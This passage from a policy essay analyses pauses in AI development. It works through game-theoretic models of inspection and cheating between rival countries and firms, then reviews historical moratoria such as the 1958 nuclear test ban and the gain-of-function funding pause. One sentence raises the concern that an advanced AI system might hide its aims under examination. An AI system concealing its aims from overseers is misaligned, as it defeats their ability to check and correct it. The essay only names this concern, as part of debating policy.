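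This reversal occurs only when trust is low, but that is when governments are most likely to invest in monitoring. A modest improvement in monitoring could undo an informal understanding without being good enough to replace it.

In the model, firms also cannot restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if they could, the threat of restarting could lead both firms to stop earlier, but could also sustain a race beyond the upper bound.

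### What monitoring must do and what it may cost

The joint pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* depends on such a threat to resume. The pause lasts 36 months, and safety research continues throughout. Either country could secretly break it, and each values the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
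| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In these illustrative payoffs, survival is worth 1 and full control of the technology is worth another 4, but no evidence shows how much either government values them. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both race.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would discover a secret advance, and w the response window, which is how long the other country has to answer before the advance becomes decisive. The cheat escapes discovery in time with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. Otherwise the other country restarts, and both get 1.0. A country will keep to the pause if

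2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that m has to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, or about 0.383 / w.

Each country also has to want the agreement. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m, so m can't be more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions:

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 0.056.

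The window therefore has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Monitoring that is just good enough to deter cheating provides only modest security. With a window of 12 months, it would discover a secret advance in time in only 32 percent of cases. That chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a race is so much worse than the pause. Reducing a cheat's chance of success from 68 to 10 percent would require monitoring that costs 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

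### Why the agreement runs out of time

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes. This catch-up time is the leader's response window. In the model, the window for responding to a secret advance by the leader is fixed at 12 months.

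Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and the total doubles every six months. A follower that restarts later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
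| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter a secret advance would outweigh the agreement's benefits, and both countries would rather race, even if neither had broken a rule or changed its aims.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
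|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months. It would then hold until month 31.8, when so little of the pause would be left that the leader would restart on schedule before a rival that cheated could catch up.

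In the example, matched safety research, by contrast, reduces the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, so cooperation is worth 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

The follower's computing power matters even more than these improvements. A follower with as much of it as the leader needs to copy less, and would catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months. The agreement could not begin at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost. Evenly matched rivals therefore need much better inspectors here, although they are often said to make good partners for arms control.

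The agreement also depends on what a country does after it catches the other cheating. It will restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53 percent instead of 40, with the other figures unchanged, racing would be worth less than 0.6. The country would then keep waiting, and its threat to restart would not be credible, as in the earlier scenario with an 80 percent risk from racing.

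The agreement probably looks too fragile in the model because a secret advance counts as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the underlying scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to develop AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. A cheating follower therefore wins only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it against the leader immediately.

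### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer pause in Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* offers its own condition as a test of Plan A.

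With the example's values, Plan A fails because the planned pause is 60 months and cooperation lasts only 18.9. Planning a longer pause doesn't extend cooperation much. In a version of the model with slower AI progress and a planned pause of 72 months, cooperation lasts 19.1 months, or 27.8 with matched safety research.

For a 60-month pause, the model's equations give the follower a catch-up time of only about 1.2 months near the end. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the example, and the leader would have to be able to restart almost immediately. A government that needed a month to confirm a finding and agree on a response could not meet that standard.

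These figures don't apply directly to Plan A, because the model starts its pause when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and Plan A would start later. More importantly, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If the inspectors who count chips also enforced a limit on the number of chips, as the drafted treaty with compute limits would require, the catch-up time would stay at about a year or more. For a five-year pause, a limit on chips would probably matter more than better inspection of training runs, although hidden chips would defeat both.

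Plan A may also have a better response to cheating than racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites Plan A among proposals that would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A country could carry out that threat without racing itself, so the threat could be credible even if racing were very risky. But carrying it out could start a war, and a government may hesitate to risk that over ambiguous evidence of cheating.

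A pause also requires the follower to stay behind and trust that the leader won't exploit its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Breaking a public promise would damage a government's reputation, but the gains from overwhelming power could be much larger than that damage. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have that power. The follower faces the problem Strotz described, except that it must rely on a rival government, rather than its own later self, to keep to a plan.

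Patell and Guest think reassurance is hard if everyone is certain that one country will gain such power, but more feasible if they are unsure. A rival then needs only enough confidence to make a preventive attack unattractive, and the reassurance has to last only until the balance of power changes. A five-year pause would need at least that much confidence for at least that long.

### Slowing down without a treaty

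Firms may be able to slow down without inspectors or a government agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. Both firms face a hazard only if the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research.

Suppose a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and safety research moves half as fast. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each loses half of its 10 percent net growth, or 5 points a year. A firm that slows alone loses half of 30 percent, or 15 points a year. With a constant hazard, these two losses are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem.

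If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 5 and 15 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do. Above 15 percent, it is no longer an equilibrium for firms to race regardless of what their rivals do. A leader that is level with safety research then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the hazard is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

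Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research moved nine tenths as fast as AI, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 3 percent, because firms would give up much less growth by slowing to its pace.

Hidden progress weakens this kind of restraint. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm can race for some time before its rival notices. In the example, with a discount rate of 12 percent and a hazard of 6 percent a year, pacing survives only if rivals learn of such progress within about 17 months. At a hazard of 10 percent, they could take almost eight years to find out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Besides checking safeguards, the evaluators would then reassure competitors through their reports.

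In this model, more danger makes restraint easier, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* it could make the threat behind an agreement empty. One reason for the difference is that a country that cheats successfully in *Agreements Have a Clock* can win lasting control, while a firm that cheats in this model gains only extra profits, which it keeps as long as disaster doesn't strike. Which model fits better depends on whether the leaders of an AI race expect to win a market or power over everyone else.

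### How people behaved in an experimental race

These models assume that firms and governments calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

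In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

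From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

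Participants responded most clearly to their opponents' choices. Participants who had just chosen safely had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing unsafe development next if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. That effect appears after rounds in which both players chose safely, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

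The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions failed, and they caution that the patterns don't show what caused what. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides. Still, the results fit the idea that expectations about a rival matter at least as much as the size of the danger. If people hurry when a rival does, they may also hold back when a rival does, provided they can see it holding back.

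### Whether stopping alone hands over the lead

A common argument against restraint is that a company or country that slows down will lose the lead to a less careful rival. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. In this argument, if the rival's AI is just as dangerous, the same catastrophe happens anyway, and if it is safe, the rival gains the power.

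*Agreements Have a Clock* uses the AI Futures Project's risk figures to test what the leading country can achieve alone. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the first country to complete its development can then neutralise the danger from its rival's AI, and if the rival instead carries on and remains dangerous.

| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
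| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone puts 5% of computation into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone keeps to a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone makes its researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The argument overstates how quickly a leader loses its position. The leader here can stop for 12 months before its rival catches up. If finishing first ends the danger, stopping for that year reduces the risk from 80 to 29 percent. Racing also preserves less of a lead than it seems to, because every advance gives the rival something new to copy.

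After 12 months, though, the leader will fall behind if it keeps pausing without the rival's cooperation. And if the rival's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the leader can still pause, but doing so reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

The timing of restraint also matters. A cap on risk and a rule requiring researchers to use older models both slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, so a rival can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Both policies are therefore worse than an open race if the danger ends once one developer finishes. Before adopting either, a government should consider what its rivals will be doing in those last months.

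Another reply is that predicting that a rival will not stop can make the prediction true. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a middle range in which two firms may race only because each expects the other to, although both would do better if they expected restraint. A company that keeps announcing that its rivals will never slow down makes it harder for firms to expect restraint from each other.

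A leader can also change the gap. If better security halved the rate at which the rival copies its advances, the longest pause it could take alone would rise from 12 to about 15 months, and the risk after that pause would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Sharing safety research helps most if the rival carries on. If the rival adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause would be 47 percent instead of 94. The leader should therefore share safety advances while protecting those that make its models more capable, but much research contributes to both.

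## How earlier moratoria held and how they ended

Governments and companies have promised to stop other dangerous or costly activities, and in some cases their response to new evidence is documented. Of these promises, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest to a pause between AI rivals. It began as a one-year promise and lasted almost three years.

### A test ban that outlasted its promise

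In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), they concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries held last-minute tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

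The Soviet Union kept testing for some days after that, as Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). His offer included an exception for this case, but the United States did not use it.

The next evidence came from American underground explosions in October 1958, which suggested that the control posts would miss more underground tests than the scientists had thought. The scientists had based their estimate for such tests largely on a single explosion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. The new data made the treaty talks harder, because the United States now wanted more inspections on Soviet soil. The data turned out to have exaggerated the problem, according to Burr and Montford, so a government that had promised to act on the first new finding would have acted on a mistake.

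The United States extended its promise not to test once, to 31 December 1959. The Soviet Union replied that it would not test until another country did. TIME pointed out that the Americans would therefore take the blame for going first. At a White House meeting that December, Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested privately continuing the moratorium week by week while saying publicly that the country had no present intention of testing. Vice President Richard Nixon feared that this would amount to an indefinite moratorium. The defence secretary complained that officials had always found some reason, such as a visit by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, to put off even safety experiments, and that they would find more reasons in summits and elections.

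On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing and promised only to announce it first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The country then went another 20 months without testing, longer than the 14 months covered by its earlier promise not to test. The United States and the Soviet Union each preferred not to test as long as the other held back, and neither wanted to be seen resuming first.

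That changed in the summer of 1961, when the two sides came close to war over Berlin. On 1 September, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. It had been preparing them secretly for many months, President Kennedy said in an address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that Western threats had left him no choice, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He also complained that nobody condemned France for its tests, which had begun in 1960. He could argue that another country had gone first, but he had tolerated the French tests for a year and a half, and he gave Berlin as his main reason. Rivalry ended the moratorium, since nobody had learnt anything about fallout or detection that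 made testing look safer.

The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. Two years earlier, Defence Secretary McElroy had decided against spending most of the $30 million to $40 million needed to be ready for a large series in 1960 (*Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*). This was sensible while the talks might still succeed, but it gave an advantage to a rival that was preparing in secret. Kennedy said his government had studied keeping the laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. A threat to restart if a rival cheats therefore weakens during a long pause, even if the government intends to carry it out.

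Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. In January 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* also ruled out another indefinite moratorium. The treaty that the three powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The treaty lasted, partly because it restricted less than a full ban would have. Burr and Montford call it a public health success that also made underground testing routine and so helped the arms race continue. An AI treaty could similarly let AI development continue if it banned the large training runs that inspectors can find but still allowed research on algorithms.

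### A funding pause with a condition but no deadline

In October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Supporters of this work, known as gain-of-function research, say it helps them spot dangerous natural strains early, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in under a year. An agency head could make an exception for urgent work.

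The US pause on funding gain-of-function research halted 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and lasted 38 months. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and delivered its recommendations in June 2016. Eighteen months later, the health department published a framework for reviewing proposals, and the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) restored funding.

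The government lifted the pause when its condition was met, although more than two years late. But the condition required only that a policy exist, and did not specify how good it had to be. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported experts' doubts that day. One of the policy's eight criteria required that no safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought researchers could always meet it by asking a narrow enough question. Tom Inglesby, who heads a centre for health security, would have liked to see the policy working before the pause ended.

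In May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) reversed course, blaming the previous administration for lax oversight. The National Institutes of Health stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function work and said it intended to suspend existing grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Fourteen months later, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for the dangerous category and sent borderline proposals to an independent review body. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition. Borderline work remains suspended until agencies issue their guidance,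 due within 180 days, and the review body is set up.

It is hard to say whether new evidence or new aims brought the pause back. The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, gave any government a reason to reconsider. But the order came less than four months after a new president took office, and the detailed risk assessment from the first pause was nine years old by then. Microbiologists still disagree with the result, and their professional society warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

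### Limits that gave way when they began to bind

The US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 to bind itself to eliminating the federal deficit. The Act set yearly deficit targets that fell from about $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the target, automatic cuts would close the gap, half from defence and half from other programmes.

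A first round of cuts, worth about $12 billion, took effect in 1986. The targets then became harder to meet, and in 1987 Congress raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the balanced budget to 1993. By the autumn of 1990, the law required about $85 billion of cuts, roughly a third of the spending subject to them, and Congress replaced the targets instead of making the cuts.

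The rule failed partly because its penalty was too large. Congress had meant the threat of cuts to be so unpleasant that they would never be needed, but by 1990 it was clear that Congress wouldn't carry them out. The trigger also depended on forecasts, so the government could avoid cuts by using optimistic assumptions or moving a payment into another fiscal year. The deficit rose in a recession even if Congress had done nothing wrong, which gave legislators a respectable reason to relax the rule. The replacement law lasted longer. It capped spending, which Congress controls directly. A limit on compute has the same advantage over a limit on risk, because AI developers directly control how much compute they use.

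European fishing ministers' commitment is weaker but has a longer record. Each year they set the next year's catch limits after an international body of marine scientists advises them. The fisheries researcher Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the limits with the advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and the limits exceeded it by an average of 20 percent.

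Scientists advised that no North Sea cod be caught in 2003. The EU and Norway instead cut the limit by almost half, to 27,300 tonnes, and kept it there for the next two years while the scientists repeated their advice. Ministers responded to the evidence with a cut large enough to hurt many fishing towns, but they slowed fishing rather than stopping it. The boats already existed and their owners had loans to repay, like the stranded data centres in the earlier example.

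An AI regulator could easily make the same compromise. In the numerical example, going ahead at half scale after a warning is worth −5, which is better than −10 but still worse than stopping, even though it might look like a fair balance between the developer and the evaluator.

### A stopping rule that companies usually have reason to obey

In many large clinical trials, an independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running. The company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see these results. The committee recommends stopping if the treatment proves clearly better or clearly harmful, using a boundary that the trial's designers set in advance.

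The boundary has to allow for repeated looks. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and applies the usual 5 percent standard each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of declaring at some point that the drug makes a difference. One common solution, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, demands overwhelming evidence early and relaxes towards the end. With five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5 percent, it gives these limits:

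| Share of the data collected | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of a difference that large if the treatment has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

To protect patients, committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. The difference crossed the boundary for stopping the trial because of deaths. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost at once, after spending about $800 million on it.

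It is hard to know how often companies follow such advice, because the committees' work is confidential and a company that overrode a committee would have little reason to publicise it.

Several features make this commitment stronger than the others. The company doesn't see the interim evidence, so it can't shape it. The boundary exists before anyone knows who will benefit from moving it. Most importantly, stopping was in Pfizer's own interest once the committee reported. Regulators were very unlikely to approve a drug that raised the death rate, and patients' families would have sued.

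An AI developer that ignores a warning may still be able to sell the model, so a committee of this kind would have much more influence if the developer also needed approval to release it.

### Pauses that outlive their reason

Some critics of an AI pause argue that a temporary pause would tend to become indefinite, whatever its supporters intended.

They argue that the standard of proof could make a pause hard to end. The most serious worry about advanced AI is that a system might hide its aims even under close examination. If a government won't let development restart until developers prove that this isn't happening, they may be unable to do so for decades. Meanwhile, chips improve and researchers find better methods, so the first training run after the pause would bring a sudden jump in capability. Officials who foresee the jump have another reason to extend the pause. People who want to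 protect jobs, or who simply dislike change, may join the original supporters and keep backing the pause after the safety problem is solved.

The critics also think a long pause would become steadily more oppressive. As training gets cheaper, more people can do it in secret, and enforcement has to reach further into ordinary computing and research. They fear this would eventually require something close to a world government with powers of mass surveillance. Meanwhile, people would go without the medical treatments and higher incomes that AI could have brought.

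Germany is one of the main precedents for commitments to pause AI development. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its government put a three-month hold on a plan to run nuclear plants for longer. That summer parliament voted to phase the plants out, and the last ones closed in 2023. Bans on human cloning and on editing inherited human genes have also lasted, with no obvious end. In the United States, building a nuclear power plant remained legal, but strict regulation helped keep nuclear capacity almost flat for decades after 1990.

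These examples are weaker evidence than they seem that temporary moratoria become permanent. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had relaxed it only in 2010, so the three-month moratorium returned the country to an older policy. Few companies or governments had much to gain from ending the moratorium on human cloning. The critics also count the 1958 test moratorium as one that became permanent, but the two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests after it ended and before the treaty. The gain-of-function pause is usually cited as a counterexample because it was short, but it lasted three times as long as planned, and a partial ban followed eight years later.

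The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a clearer case of a short pause. Biologists called for it in 1974. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep the most dangerous ones on hold. They could restart quickly because they could sort experiments by risk and didn't have to declare all of them safe.

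Supporters of an AI pause similarly reply that regulators could approve particular systems as researchers learn how to check them, and keep restrictions on the rest, so the pause could end without a general proof. Another reply is that voters and governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted the surveillance that the critics describe. The critics' case also has some internal tension, because if the rewards for breaking a pause are as large as they think, the pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever. They can answer that trying to prevent the collapse could do great damage. That is true, but it is a reason to limit enforcement powers as well as the length of the pause.

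A pause is most likely to outlast the reason for it when few people notice its drawbacks. The gain-of-function pause affected 21 projects, and hardly any voters could have named one. Frontier AI has customers, investors and generals who would keep asking when a pause would end. For the best-known laboratories, restarting too early looks like the greater danger. A pause on smaller or less profitable kinds of AI research could more easily last too long.

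### End dates and restart conditions

Doubt about whether work will restart lowers the value of starting a pause, even for people who would never want an indefinite one. In the numerical example, waiting for the test and obeying it is worth 4.68, and scaling up at once is worth 3.8. Suppose the body will obey any warning but will restart after an all-clear only with probability s. The pause is then worth 4.68 × s, which is more than 3.8 only if s is above 81 percent.

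If the body might also ignore a warning, it needs to be even more reliable. If it has a 90 percent chance of keeping each promise, the pause is worth 3.92, barely better than no pause. At 85 percent each, the pause is worth 3.55, and the body should scale up at once. Anyone who wants governments to be willing to pause therefore has good reason to care about how they will restart.

A sunset clause ends a pause on a set date unless the body that imposed it renews it. The gain-of-function pause had a one-year target, but missing it had no consequences. With a sunset clause, officials would have had to defend an extension in October 2015.

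However, a pause can continue past its expiry date. The American promise not to test expired at the end of 1959, but the pause went on because testing first would still have been politically damaging. An expiry date also lets everyone prepare to resume. McElroy had planned to resume American tests no earlier than February 1960, just after the original suspension ended, and an AI developer could similarly prepare its next large run for the day a pause lapsed.

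The larger problem is that a simple sunset clause ends the pause on the expiry date whether the test has produced no result or a warning. In the example, if there is no result by then, the chance of danger is still 20 percent and going ahead is worth +2, so a lapse does little harm. If there has been a warning, going ahead is worth −10, yet opponents of the pause need only block a renewal vote to end it. The clause should let the pause lapse automatically only if no warning is outstanding. If one is, ending the pause should require a recorded decision that explains what has changed.

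Restart conditions need the same care. A procedural condition, such as adopting a policy, is easy to meet, but a weak policy meets it as well as a strong one. A condition based on evidence protects people better but might never be met. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky would end a pause once it was clear how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and pause again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought this process might take decades. Restarting in steps doesn't require proof about every future system, but someone still has to decide what counts as negligible risk.

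Restarting in steps would also reduce the jump in capability that the critics fear. Karnofsky himself warned that if a government banned large training runs but let research on methods and chips continue, progress could be much faster than normal once the ban ended. A restart rule could first allow only runs well below the old limit, then allow larger ones after each round of tests.

The legal form of a moratorium matters too. Karnofsky thought one passed by Congress would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought one made by executive order would be bad if it left progress on chips and algorithms untouched, because the next president would be likely to overturn it. American policy on virus research has gone back and forth in roughly this way. Laboratories that expect a reversal have little reason to dismiss staff or change direction, so they wait, and the pause achieves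 less than it would if they expected it to last.

### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to estimate how often promises to stop fail. They are also well known because something dramatic happened. If a body stops after seeing a warning and is proved right, there may be no disaster to write about, and if it stops for no good reason, people may never find out. Fishing limits are an exception, since researchers could count hundreds of decisions. But a minister who sets the cod limit too high can lower it next December, while a mistake about a dangerous AI system might leave no chance to correct it.

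None of these cases involved a field moving as fast as AI. The gain-of-function review took 38 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall to about a 290th of its starting level in that time. AI also involves more money. The $800 million that Pfizer had spent on torcetrapib over many years is less than a tenth of Anthropic's estimated computing bill for a single quarter of 2026.

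Some of the differences favour an AI pause. Kennedy's weapons scientists had little to do during the moratorium, whereas AI researchers could study the models they already had, and their employers could go on selling those models. That should make it easier to keep teams together during a halt and to restart afterwards, but it would also leave a developer better prepared to break the pause.
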